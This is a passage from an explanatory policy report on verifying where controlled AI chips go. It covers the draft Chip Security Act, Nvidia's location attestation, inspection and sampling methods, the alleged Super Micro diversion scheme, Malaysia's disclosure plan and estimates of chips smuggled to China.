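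This neutrality would make the law workable for H100s, which Fleet Intelligence cannot attest, because someone can still count them. It would also leave the law's strength up to the Secretary, who could require "periodic" audits every month or every three years. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a supporter, has said that "any chip that leaves the United States should be tagged", but under this draft a chip could leave untagged, with only a promise of an annual inventory.

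Nvidia's programme has no equivalent to the draft's duty to report. If Nvidia held the export licence and had credible information that a customer's GPUs had moved, it would have to report this without waiting for an audit. But the draft does not define "credible information", so an exporter that wanted to protect a customer could assume that a server had stopped sending data because it was under repair.

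The Act would only partly cover two groups of chips. Chips already abroad would need no mechanism until someone moved or resold them. And because only holders of a licence or other authorisation must report diversion, an exporter that sent chips to Poland without needing a licence would apparently have to secure them but not report if they were diverted.

The draft allows but does not require the Secretary of Commerce to keep a record of every covered product abroad, including its location and current user, and to demand this information from licence holders. This power could matter more than any of the mechanisms because the record would give inspectors the inventory they now lack.

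### The improved mechanisms

The assessment of better mechanisms, which the bill at one stage called "secondary" requirements, must cover their cost, their effect on chip performance, and new vulnerabilities. It must also estimate a smuggler's cost of defeating each one at scale, which is what matters for deterring resellers.

At one stage, the bill's list of methods to study included checking what a chip is computing and altering illegally acquired chips. To encourage the adoption of better mechanisms, the draft also lets the Secretary process licences faster for chips that have them. From the second year, annual reports to Congress may recommend looser export controls for such chips. That could benefit a country like Malaysia, where buyers now need a licence.

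### Progress through Congress

A House committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026. In July, reports said it would be added to the Senate's version of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence policy bill. The Senate text included it by 11 November, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). The text also included the AI Overwatch Act, which would give Congress more say over chip exports, and the Match Act, which would press American allies to stop selling chipmaking equipment to China. The White House had discussed the measures with lawmakers but had not endorsed them.

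The defence bill is a useful vehicle for other legislation because it has passed every year for half a century, but lobbyists can still get measures removed from it. In 2025, Nvidia led a campaign, with White House backing, that removed the Gain AI Act, which would have given American companies priority access to AI chips. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the three bills have now survived the negotiations in which such removals usually happen. People who spoke anonymously said that Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed on 3 December, and that the bills had undergone minimal changes.

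At that point the negotiators had not released the final text and Congress had not passed the package. Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) quotes Brendan Steinhauser, head of the advocacy group The Alliance for Secure AI, who put the chance that at least a couple of the measures would pass at up to 65%. Scott's approval the same day probably makes that estimate too low.

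### Objections and replies

The industry's main technical complaint has been that tracking is unproven on a large scale. Eastland reports that Nvidia and other companies in an industry group called it untested and possibly infeasible. Nvidia's announcement on 30 November weakens the claim that it is infeasible, since the company now requires customers to do it. The claim that it is untested is stronger, because Nvidia has released no error rates. The bill's supporters can answer that the draft calls only for techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" when the bill becomes law, so the Secretary could begin with inventories and add timing later. Staffing would then be the problem, because inventories require people to count the chips.

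A second worry is that the checks could create security holes. Every data centre that lets landmark servers through its firewall adds a way in for attackers, and a central record of GPUs with their locations and firmware versions would help them choose targets. Making the agent read-only limits the damage, and publishing its code lets customers look for flaws. The draft requires the Secretary to give priority to confidentiality and cybersecurity when imposing improved mechanisms. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives more attention to the opposite weakness, that a capable state could copy a chip's key. Counting serial numbers in person avoids both problems.

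Customers may also fear that a chip able to report its location could one day be shut off remotely. The draft addresses this in a clause stating that nothing in it directs the Secretary to require a kill switch, a mechanism that confines a chip to an area, or any location hardware built into the chip. The clause is weaker than a ban, because the Secretary could still argue that other laws allow such a requirement. The fear has some basis, since several research proposals for secure hardware include such a shutdown to keep smugglers from disconnecting their chips.

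China has raised the same concern from the buyer's side. In July 2025, about two weeks after the date of the House draft, its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back-door risks in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors. Making the agent open source only partly addresses the concern, because a buyer who suspects hidden functions will look for them in the firmware, which the agent's code does not reveal. But Nvidia writes that firmware whether or not the chip reports its location, so a buyer who distrusts the company has the same reason to worry without the Chip Security Act, which would mainly make the suspicion easier to believe.

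That could reduce sales. In China the loss would be small, at least for now. Eastland reports that Nvidia earned $2.4 billion there from less advanced chips in the three months to October 2026, has since stopped selling its licensed H200s and has told investors to expect no revenue from the country. The risk is greater in countries such as Malaysia and Brazil, whose buyers might turn to a foreign supplier with fewer checks. The draft addresses this by requiring the Secretary to assess foreign competitors every year and allowing the Secretary to extend American controls to their chips. If those controls fail to protect the law's goals, the Secretary may waive the law's requirements after giving Congress seven days' notice and a quantitative analysis.

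Compliance also costs money, as The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* notes, and honest buyers will bear some of that cost. Richard Rudometkin is a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, an American company that sells Nvidia servers and has a hub in Malaysia. He complained to Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, that the November rule had added a whole new layer of compliance for customers who had already passed background checks. He was more positive about Fleet Intelligence, and said that if promising to install it would help his customers get their GPUs approved, his company would do it.

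## Inspections, shipping records and return requests

Fleet Intelligence and landmark servers work only on chips that are switched on and connected. People can also check older chips and servers still in their boxes by reading the paperwork, visiting the building, viewing it by video, or asking the owner to send a chip in. Avellar and Grunewald describe five such checks. They rate, from their own judgement rather than tests, how reliably each would detect diversion by state-linked buyers, firms hiding behind shell companies, and brokers set up to resell chips.

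| Check | Rating | What a pass shows |
|---|---|---|
| Matching export documents | Low | The papers for a shipment agree with one another |
| On-site inspection | High | The hardware in the building matched the list on the day of the visit |
| Fixed video cameras | Medium | The hardware in view has stayed where it was |
| Video walkthrough directed by an auditor | Medium | The hardware that staff filmed matches the list |
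| Random return requests | High | The owner can produce a particular chip within a day or two |

### Matching the documents

The checker picks a random sample of chips and follows each one through the paperwork from the maker to the building. The export licence, purchase order, invoice, export filing and customer's statement of use should all give the same parties, quantities and destination. The checker then compares these details with the carrier's tracking data, the air waybill or bill of lading, and the warehouse's receiving log. The exporter's own compliance staff, an outside auditor or BIS could do this. BIS already has the authority, though it is unclear how systematically BIS uses it. Avellar and Grunewald think language models could do much of the reading.

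If a licence, an invoice and a waybill all list 800 GPUs for a company in Johor but the warehouse logged only 640, an auditor can ask about the other 160. But if the company logged all 800 and shipped them to Shenzhen a week later, the documents would still match. American suppliers are generally not liable for what happens after a resale unless they knew that the reseller meant to divert the chips. The foreign reseller is liable under American law, but an auditor may have no way to see its records. The two researchers conclude that comparing records is mainly useful for confirming that American companies and their foreign subsidiaries are not selling directly to prohibited customers.

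Malaysia is now trying a version of this check. The trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said investigators would go through customs declarations and shipping manifests to find out whether anyone had re-exported GPUs, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions*. He had not yet seen any document showing that data-centre tenants had done so. The lack of such documents is only weak evidence that no tenant re-exported GPUs, because a smuggler has no reason to list them on a manifest.

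### Visiting the building

Before an on-site inspection, the owner sends in the export licence, a list of serial numbers, a map of the racks, the shipping and receiving logs, and the names and credentials of the staff who will accompany the inspectors. The inspectors come from BIS or an accredited audit firm and may arrive unannounced. They read the serial numbers on a random sample of chips and compare them with the list and with what the owner reported to BIS. They also photograph the hardware, recording the time and location, and write up any discrepancies.

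An inspection depends on an inventory list, which most owners have no duty to keep. But foreign data centres with Data Center Validated End User status, a special approval from BIS, must keep inventory logs and report twice a year. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that BIS could extend this duty to other owners.

### The Super Micro case

Super Micro Computer (Supermicro) is a Californian company that builds servers with Nvidia chips. On 19 March 2026, prosecutors in New York unsealed an indictment of three men associated with the company. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw was a co-founder, board member and senior vice president, and Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a manager in the Taiwan office. Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was a contractor whom prosecutors call a "fixer". The following account comes from the prosecutors, and Liaw denies the charges.

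According to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, Liaw and Chang worked with brokers who had customers in China. They directed executives of a Southeast Asian company, which prosecutors call "Company-1", to order servers as if for its own use. Super Micro assembled many of these servers in the United States and shipped them through Taiwan to Company-1. A logistics firm then repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. At least $510 million worth went to China without a licence in a few weeks of April and May 2025.

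Super Micro's compliance staff noticed how much Company-1 was buying, put shipments on hold and began audits. Prosecutors allege that Liaw and Chang worked to get the holds lifted. *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) recounts that Chang allegedly managed the auditors' access and arranged for a "friendly" auditor. He also allegedly helped produce false leases that made it look as if Company-1 had enough data-centre space for everything it had bought.

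The defendants also allegedly staged thousands of "dummy" servers, non-working replicas, where Company-1 claimed to be storing the real ones. Super Micro's auditors inspected one such warehouse in August 2025. In December, the Commerce Department came to do a post-shipment verification, a check that exported goods are where they should be. Before the visit, Sun and a broker allegedly unboxed some of the same replicas and used a hair dryer to transfer labels and serial-number stickers to the replicas and the boxes. They then repacked the replicas in Super Micro's boxes. Surveillance cameras recorded them.

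Prosecutors also accuse Sun of making false statements to the Commerce officer, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. Citing the indictment, Avellar and Grunewald write that one defendant posed as an assistant from the facility's local law firm. The Justice Department describes this as an attempt to pass the inspection, but its announcement does not report whether the officer was convinced.

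On 8 October 2026 Sun pleaded guilty to conspiring to break export controls, smuggle goods, defraud the United States and obstruct justice. Constantin (2026) reports in *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* that his sentencing is due in September 2027 and that Chang has not appeared in court. Gerut (2026) reports in *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme* that Liaw's trial has moved from November 2026 to March 2027. The delay came after his lawyer revealed that Super Micro had received a grand jury subpoena, which might produce documents useful to the defence.

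Super Micro is not a defendant. An investigation commissioned by its board found no evidence that current senior managers knew of the scheme or that the company had sold controlled products to banned buyers. The second finding does not contradict the indictment, because the alleged direct buyer was a Southeast Asian company. Taiwanese authorities detained four Super Micro employees for questioning in July. According to Mint's *What to know about Super Micro Computer*, Singapore's Home Affairs Ministry announced in November that it was investigating possible false declarations over server purchases and complained that Super Micro's cooperation was limited, which the company disputes.

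If the allegations are true, a check that counts boxes or reads labels can fail completely, because the dummy servers would have produced the right number of boxes with the right serial numbers. It is also easy to disguise real Nvidia hardware by changing its labels. Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling military grade AI chips* reports that, in an unrelated case, prosecutors accuse a New York man of having Nvidia's labels replaced with those of a made-up brand, "SANDKYAN".

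Inspectors therefore have to test for something that a replica lacks. Avellar and Grunewald advise them to check that equipment works, check stickers for signs of tampering, and compare the people they meet with the credentials sent in advance. Avellar and Grunewald also suggest screening by serial number and confirming by attestation. In a warehouse, this would mean unpacking a few boxes that the inspectors choose and finding somewhere to plug in the servers.

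The warehouse was also a clue, because a company that had really paid billions for computing power would lose money every month its servers stayed in boxes. Some delay between delivery and installation is normal, so full boxes prove nothing by themselves. But inspectors could have asked to see the leased data-centre space where the servers were supposed to go, and a company with a forged lease would have had no such space to show them.

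The "high" rating for on-site inspection therefore fits a visit in which inspectors choose the machines and switch them on, but it looks too generous for one in which they only count boxes.

### Watching by video

A BIS official or an auditor can also inspect a site through cameras installed there. Avellar and Grunewald propose a live session over an encrypted connection that the auditor controls. Each camera would have a cryptographic certificate, so the auditor could tell which camera the footage came from, and would stamp its footage with the time and location. Each camera would also be in view of another, which would record anyone tampering with it. Laser scanners could detect anything that crossed an invisible boundary around the racks.

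The main danger is fake video. Software can now generate a convincing scene in real time, so an owner might replace the feed from an empty hall with video of a full one. The camera's certificate makes this harder, provided that the owner can't extract it or point the camera at a screen. Suitable equipment may be hard to buy. The two researchers found one off-the-shelf camera with the right kind of certificate but could not confirm that it records its location or the time.

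Cameras can show what happens between inspections, although a good replica is at least as hard to distinguish from a real server on camera as in person. An inspector who arrived at the Company-1 warehouse in December would have seen neatly labelled boxes, but prosecutors say the surveillance footage shows how the labels got there. Someone outside the scheme watching that footage live could have raised the alarm.

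Where an owner can't install fixed cameras, a member of staff can carry one through the building while the auditor gives directions. The auditor might ask to see a particular rack, have a server opened, or have the employee hold up a code the auditor has just made up. Pre-recorded footage can't respond to these requests, and a live fake would have to respond in real time. A walkthrough costs little and can be done within hours of an alarm. However, server rooms look much alike, so the auditor may not be able to tell which building is being shown. Staff should therefore film the outside of the building too, and the auditor could insist on an unbroken shot from the street to the rack. Signed location data would help, but it could be spoofed, like any GPS reading that the owner controls.

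### Calling chips back

In a return request, BIS or an auditor picks serial numbers at random, and the owners have 24 to 48 hours to ship those chips to a nearby American embassy, consulate or trade office. Staff there check each chip against the records and send it back. If a chip arrives late, shows signs of tampering or does not arrive at all, the next step is an investigation or a visit. Nobody uses this method yet. Avellar and Grunewald propose starting in a few high-risk countries, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

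Return requests work well against replicas because the verifier can examine the chip in its own lab. The staff need training, secure storage and equipment, since an owner might submit a dummy or put the requested serial number on a different chip. If a chip supports attestation, they can check its identity without relying on the label.

Meeting the deadline doesn't prove that a chip wasn't smuggled. The flight from Shenzhen to Singapore takes about four hours, so a smuggler with a cooperative buyer could bring one chip back within a day. The proposal would require owners to use an established courier such as DHL, so that its records show where the parcel started, but the smuggler could hand it over after landing. This is easy to do once, but doing it for dozens of randomly chosen chips that the buyer has installed and wants to use is expensive and likely to go wrong.

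Owners would dislike losing chips, even for a few days. The researchers reply that data centres already replace faulty GPUs, and BIS could lend replacements from a reserve. One study of 1,056 A100s and H100s found that about 0.45% needed replacing each year. The researchers expect return requests to add only a small fraction to the work of replacing chips. That is true if BIS spreads a few dozen requests over a country with 100,000 chips, where owners already replace about 450 a year, but not if it wants to be confident about each owner. An owner with 2,000 chips would normally replace about nine a year, so 59 return requests would be more than six times the usual number. The next calculation shows why BIS might ask for 59.

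### How many chips to check

Inspectors cannot examine every chip, but a random sample can reveal a great deal. If a share *f* of the chips is missing, the chance that one randomly chosen chip is present is 1 − *f*. The chance that *n* of them are all present is (1 − *f*)^*n*, so the chance of finding at least one missing is

*P* = 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

With 5% missing and 59 checks, (0.95)^59 is just under 0.05, so the inspectors have a 95% chance of finding at least one gap.

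| Share of chips missing | Checks needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 1% | 299 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 20% | 14 |

The size of the stock hardly affects how many checks inspectors need. Fifty-nine checks are enough for 10,000 chips or a million. Inspectors need slightly fewer for a small stock, because each chip they find makes the next one more likely to be missing. If five chips out of 100 are missing, they need 45 checks.

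In the earlier example, where smugglers diverted 200 of a country's 10,000 chips, inspectors would need to check 149. If smugglers had diverted only 20, inspectors would need to check about 1,400. Sampling is therefore a poor way to detect the loss of a few servers, though it works well for large diversions.

The checks also have to be independent. Eight-GPU servers usually move as a unit, so an inspector who opens eight servers and reads all 64 chips has made only eight independent checks. If 5% of the servers were missing, those checks would have a 34% chance of finding at least one. Missing servers also tend to come from the same owner, so an inspector who makes 59 checks in one compliant data centre learns nothing about a warehouse nearby. A national sample requires either many trips or return requests, which one office can send to every site in the country.

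A missing chip does not prove smuggling, because it may have failed and been discarded. If 0.45% of chips fail in a year and owners don't update the list, a sample of 59 chips from an honest owner's list has a 23% chance of including at least one discarded chip. The owner therefore needs a chance to explain, and the inspector needs a record of repairs.

### When sampling finds nothing

The formula assumes that inspectors recognise a missing chip as missing, but they can mistake a replica for the real chip. If every missing chip has a replica in its place, the chance of finding the diversion falls to 1 − (1 − *f* × *d*)^*n*, where *d* is the chance that an inspector recognises a replica when looking at one.

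| Chance of recognising a replica | Checks needed if 5% are replicas | Checks needed if all are replicas |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 59 | 1 |
| 50% | 119 | 5 |
| 10% | 598 | 29 |
| 0% | No number is enough | No number is enough |

The last row describes a check that only reads labels, so inspectors could read every sticker and find nothing wrong even if every server in the warehouse were a dummy. The 10% row is probably optimistic. It treats each look as an independent chance to spot a fake, but an inspector who doesn't notice what is odd about the first replica will probably miss it on the others, which came from the same workshop. Switching on five servers is therefore a better check than reading 5,000 stickers.

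The formula also assumes that the list inspectors sample from includes every chip. Suppose a company receives 1,200 GPUs, registers 1,000 and sends the other 200 to China. Inspectors could examine and attest all 1,000 registered GPUs and find every one in its place, because *f* is zero among the chips on the list.

As Avellar and Grunewald recount, the International Atomic Energy Agency relied heavily on inspecting particular facilities, which contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme in the late 1980s and early 1990s. Afterwards it began to use a broad range of information about each country's capabilities. The equivalent for chips is to get the list of chips from someone other than the owner, such as the maker or the customs service, and to look for undeclared data centres.

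Finally, the sample must be random. An owner who chooses which hall to show, or knows a week in advance which serial numbers the inspectors will ask for, can pass off a small stock of genuine hardware as a large one. The allegation that Chang managed the auditors' access is therefore as important as the detail about the hair dryer.

### BIS and private auditors

Avellar and Grunewald attribute the current weak enforcement largely to BIS's small budget and outdated technology. Even the $450 million requested for 2027 has to cover the whole bureau, including licensing. Site visits also take a lot of staff time. Malaysia has 55 data centres in operation. If a team of two needed about a week for each, including preparation, travel and the report, it would take more than a year to visit them all once. Not all 55 hold controlled chips, but Malaysia is only one of the five countries that BIS has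 singled out as high-risk, and yearly visits would leave smugglers plenty of time to move chips between inspections.

Under the proposed remedy, BIS would accredit private auditors to review documents, run video sessions and visit sites. BIS could make an audit a condition of exporting, and would reserve its own staff for investigations and penalties. Auditors with local expertise might also interpret a Malaysian company register better than an official in Washington. BIS would have to build a secure way to share its export filings with them, because those filings are confidential.

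Auditors may want to please whoever pays them, and the indictment alleges an example in the "friendly" auditor. Honest reviewers can also miss diversion. In 2024 a Super Micro board member examined 11 export transactions and found no evidence of it, but Gerut notes that, going by the dates in the court records, the alleged scheme was under way at the time. If 5% of transactions involved diversion, even a perfect examination of 11 random ones would have had only a 43% chance of finding one, and forged documents would have lowered that chance further. BIS could reduce auditor bias by assigning auditors itself instead of letting owners choose, and by having its own officers repeat a random share of the audits, though it would need enough officers to do so.

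Private auditors also have less power than officials. They cannot punish an owner who refuses entry, and a foreign government may not welcome private inspectors reporting to an American agency. Auditors can report a refusal, but that matters only to an owner who still needs BIS to approve more chips.

### A central register of chips

BIS needs a register of chip serial numbers to make return requests, and most other checks would work better with one. Avellar and Grunewald propose that BIS record who owns each controlled chip, including chips re-exported from third countries. The register would give inspectors lists of chips to check. It could also expose contradictions, such as the same serial number appearing in two countries or a company reporting more chips than it is known to have bought.

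The register would become less reliable with each resale. To record sales between foreign companies, BIS would need those companies to report and their governments to cooperate, and the researchers doubt that this is feasible everywhere. If both seller and buyer had to report each sale, BIS could catch an omission by one from the other's report, unless the two colluded.

Owners may reasonably object that a leak of the register would reveal their capacity to competitors and help attackers choose targets. BIS could limit the damage by giving auditors only the entries for the site they are visiting. The register would also have to include each chip's built-in identity, where it has one, because an owner could otherwise pass an inspection by putting the recorded stickers on other chips.

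### Malaysia's disclosure plan

Since July 2025 Malaysia has had rules on the export, transit and transshipment of advanced American chips. But it has no register of the chips that enter the country, so it is hard to notice when one leaves. On 1 December 2026 Johari told Parliament, "We do not even know who is importing these chips", according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*. He has asked the United States for a list of the companies that import Nvidia chips, so that officials can create records and see whether the equipment later leaves the country.

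On 12 November Johari announced a planned law to fill the gap. The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026) reports that data centres would have to disclose how many GPUs they import and how much electricity they use. The government also wants to know each data centre's location and the operators and large cloud companies behind it. Johari claimed that some parties had rented space in Malaysian data centres, imported GPUs and then re-exported them, but he later told reporters he had seen no documents proving it.

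The duty will cover only GPUs under American export controls, according to The Jakarta Post's *Not all Malaysian data centers face new US chip curb, Minister says* (2026). The Digital Ministry expects to bring a data-centre bill to Parliament in 2027. Meanwhile, the trade ministry is gathering information from operators about their Chinese customers, but it had no details by late November. Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, calls this understandable, since operators never had to disclose such information before and most have confidentiality agreements with their clients. He also points out that many operators rent out only the building, power and cooling to tenants who bring their own chips, so these operators may know little about who ultimately uses the machines. A law that puts the duty on operators will need to cover tenants as well.

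A utility can measure a data center's electricity use without entering the building, but Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption* argues that it is almost impossible to work out the number of GPUs from that measurement. An H100 is rated at 700 watts and a B200 at 1,000, and neither necessarily draws its full rating. A hall whose GPUs use 7 megawatts might hold 10,000 H100s or 7,000 B200s at full power, or more of either at lower power. The metered total also includes electricity used by other processors, network equipment and cooling.

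The comparison can still expose large gaps. If a company declares 10,000 H100s and its hall draws half a megawatt month after month, most of the chips are barely being used, and an inspector has a reason to visit, although the chips might be waiting for installation. An owner who expected the comparison might also run cheap equipment to use up electricity. Malaysia plans to bill operators for power that they reserve but do not use, which would at least make it more expensive to fake a busy data centre.

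The plan would give Malaysian officials a count of controlled GPUs entering the country, which they do not have now. But Johari has not specified whether operators must report models and serial numbers, or whether anyone will inspect the sites. If serial numbers are not reported, an owner could sell new GPUs to China and replace them with older ones without changing the count. Johari has offered to confirm to American officials what a facility holds if they ask, but at present he would be relying on the operator's own declaration.

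## Tracing where hardware was made and where it went

Malaysia had to ask Washington who imports its chips because the best records belong to the companies that make the chips and sell them first. An investigator can follow those records from the factory towards the current owner, though they become less complete with each sale. If a chip turns up in the wrong place, the investigator can also trace it back to whoever made and ordered it.

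### From the designer to the owner

An AI chip can pass through seven companies. One designs it, and a foundry, a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs, prints the circuits on silicon wafers. A packager mounts a die, a piece cut from the wafer, on a base, often with memory chips beside it. A server builder installs the finished chip in a machine, which may then go through a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its owner.

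| Hand-off | What the records usually cover | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Designer to foundry | The design file and the number of wafers | What the finished chip will be able to do |
| Foundry to packager | The number of dies | Whether the packager combines them into something faster |
| Packager to server builder | Finished chips, which are easy to count | Very little |
| Server builder to distributor | Invoices and export filings | Who will use the machine |
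| Distributor to reseller, and reseller to owner | Private invoices | Almost everything, if the buyer lies |

The first two rows matter mostly for chips that Chinese companies design, and the last two for Nvidia's. The trail is usually lost when hardware is resold. If a reseller in Warsaw sells a server to another Polish company, neither has to tell BIS. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), proposes that BIS use its existing powers to require notice of every export, re-export and change of owner.

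*Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance*, from another think tank, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), proposes that BIS certify distributors and require them to use approved shipping companies. These companies would report to BIS and replace paper waybills with digital ones that are harder to forge. This would make it harder to redirect a shipment on its way to the buyer. It would have done less in the Super Micro case, where the servers allegedly reached the buyer, Company-1, before anyone diverted them.

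### Who is liable after a resale

The reseller in Warsaw would break American export law by sending the server to China without a licence. The American supplier is generally liable only if it knew of the plan, so its liability depends largely on what counts as knowing.

Grunewald and Fist explain that a company faces criminal penalties only if it broke the rules wilfully. BIS can fine a company without proving that it knew of the violation, but is reportedly reluctant to. Grunewald and Fist conclude that companies have an incentive to check their customers only enough to avoid legal trouble. In December 2024 the majority staff of a Senate subcommittee recommended that BIS charge companies with a "knowing" violation if they failed to investigate strong warning signs and diversion followed.

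*Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), includes a set of questions for vetting chip designers. Two of them would suit almost any sale. One is whether the final destination is a freight forwarder, a company that only ships goods for others, and the other is whether anyone seems to be paying too much. BIS calls these signs red flags. A seller who notices one has to ask about the use, the user and the destination. If the answers don't remove the doubt, the seller should ask BIS for an opinion or apply for a licence.

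Suppose a trading company that registered in Warsaw last year orders 800 H100s, asks for delivery to a freight forwarder and offers 20% above the usual price. Given these warning signs, the seller can't ship the chips and later claim ignorance. But if the buyer sends a data-centre lease and an ownership chart, the seller could reasonably conclude that the order is legitimate. Prosecutors allege that the Super Micro defendants used false leases in this way.

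The argument for holding suppliers to a stricter standard is that chip companies' large budgets and central position in the supply chain let them find out more than BIS can. As of May 2024, the bureau had six export control officers for all of East, South and Southeast Asia. But a supplier can do everything asked of it and still be deceived. If suppliers were penalized for every diversion, they might stop selling to small companies in Southeast Asia, most of which would be honest. The Senate staff's recommendation avoids much of this problem by punishing only suppliers that ignored signs of diversion.

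### How chips reach the wrong country

Most known smuggling schemes begin with a sale that looks lawful, to a company in a country where it can legally receive the chips. The company may be a shell with no real business, or a working firm that resells what it claimed to need. The chips then cross one or more borders under a false description. According to Grunewald and Fist, Chinese sellers told reporters that they bought through several distributors, used shell companies abroad and labelled shipments as tea or toys. The same methods work for other destinations. Bloomberg reported that nearly 9,000 AI chips worth $300 million went to Russia in six months through an Indian pharmaceutical company.

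CSIS argues that people underestimate evasion because they consider each tactic separately, when smugglers combine them. For example, a false customs description is of little use if the buyer is a known Chinese military supplier, and a clean shell company won't help much if the waybill names Shenzhen. Together, a shell company and a false description could get past the checks on both the buyer and the goods.

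The C4ADS study relied on trade records to find A100s and H100s on routes through Southeast Asia. Such records are useful for identifying intermediaries, because a company that has never run a data centre stands out when it imports hundreds of servers. They are much worse for measuring volume, because a search for GPUs will miss any that were labelled as toys.

Once the chips are in China, sellers have less reason to hide, because Chinese law does not forbid selling them. In 2024, the *Wall Street Journal* found more than 70 distributors and the *New York Times* found nearly 100 shops that claimed to have the chips, according to *Diversion and resale* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI. One broker arranged an order of 2,400 GPUs, large enough to trigger a mandatory inspection by Nvidia staff. Epoch AI's list of alleged smuggling leaves out diversions known to have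 failed, but it includes this order.

### Counting smuggled chips

Estimates of how many controlled AI chips reach China have grown quickly. CNAS (2023) guessed that a few hundred would arrive that year, and possibly a few thousand. Grunewald and Fist put the figure for 2024 at around 140,000, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. They describe the 140,000 as an extrapolation from known cases, though people often repeat it as if it were a count.

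Grunewald and Fist mainly estimated how many vendors were selling banned chips in China and multiplied that by how many each sold in a year. They also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings. Where sellers gave their stock, server listings averaged about 1,200 GPUs, and the total implied about 100,000 H100s. The listings could overstate supply, because two brokers might advertise the same servers and a seller might list chips it hoped to get later. Grunewald and Fist call these data patchy and probably unreliable.

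Epoch AI counted everything up to the end of 2025 in H100-equivalents, so a faster B200 counts as more than two H100s. Its researchers made two estimates and combined them.

Epoch AI's first estimate of chip smuggling to China began with smuggling that prosecutors or journalists had already reported, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. It lowered this figure for allegations that might be false or exaggerated, then raised it for smuggling that nobody had noticed. The second correction changes the total more. Suppose that 150,000 of the alleged H100-equivalents really reached China. If investigators discover 80% of all smuggling, the true total is about 190,000. If they discover 25%, it is 600,000, and if they discover 10%, it is 1.5 million. Epoch AI considered this whole range and used 25% as its middle value, partly because authorities are estimated to detect about 25% of tax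 evasion and 33% of corporate fraud, though nobody knows whether chip smuggling is as easy to detect.

The second estimate followed the CNAS method of counting vendors. For 2024 it assumed 38 to 150 vendors, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. Its median was 700,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 530,000 for the first estimate.

| Estimate | Period | Middle value | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
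| CNAS, 2023 | 2023 | Hundreds of chips | Up to the low thousands |
| Grunewald and Fist, 2025 | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
| ChinaTalk, 2025 | To the end of 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | To the end of 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The last three estimates agree fairly well, but they are not independent. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch AI borrowed CNAS's assumptions about vendors. If CNAS overestimated how much a typical vendor sells, all three are too high.

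Epoch AI's middle estimate would mean that about a third of China's AI compute was smuggled, and its upper limit would mean that most of it was. Neither figure includes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* cites analysts who believe that over a million deliberately weakened Nvidia chips reached China through grey markets. Adding this figure to the others would be a mistake, because Nvidia sold its weakened H20 in China legally before April 2025. Epoch AI puts those legal imports at almost $18 billion.

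The evidence from individual cases is much smaller and varies in strength.

| Case | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Hao Global | 1,776 H100s, which Epoch AI believes reached China | A plea deal |
| Three people in Singapore | Servers worth $390 million | Arrested on suspicion of diversion |
| Super Micro | $510 million of servers sent to China in a few weeks, out of $2.5 billion sold to Company-1 | One guilty plea, one defendant who denies the charges, one who has not appeared |
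| Megaspeed | About 50,000 GPUs unaccounted for | Under investigation; the company denies wrongdoing |

The Super Micro and Megaspeed cases account for about 252,000 of the 282,000 H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's list. Epoch AI allowed for the possibility that only half of the Super Micro servers and none of the missing Megaspeed chips reached China. If both allegations were wrong, the total would fall to about 30,000. The case for large-scale smuggling would then rest mostly on journalists' interviews with Chinese sellers, who may exaggerate their stock to attract customers, though photographs of hardware and sales contracts support some of their claims.

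### The Megaspeed record

Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs between its founding in 2023 and November 2025, for at least $4.6 billion. When Nvidia inspected Megaspeed's sites, it catalogued servers and racks equivalent to about 86,000 GPUs. The estimate of 50,000 missing GPUs is the difference between these two figures.

Some of the missing chips could have been in warehouses, in transit or at sites that Nvidia didn't visit, and Megaspeed could have sold some lawfully. An auditor could check each explanation against serial numbers, delivery notes or a buyer's records. The public evidence includes no such check, so it shows a large gap between two counts but not where the chips went.

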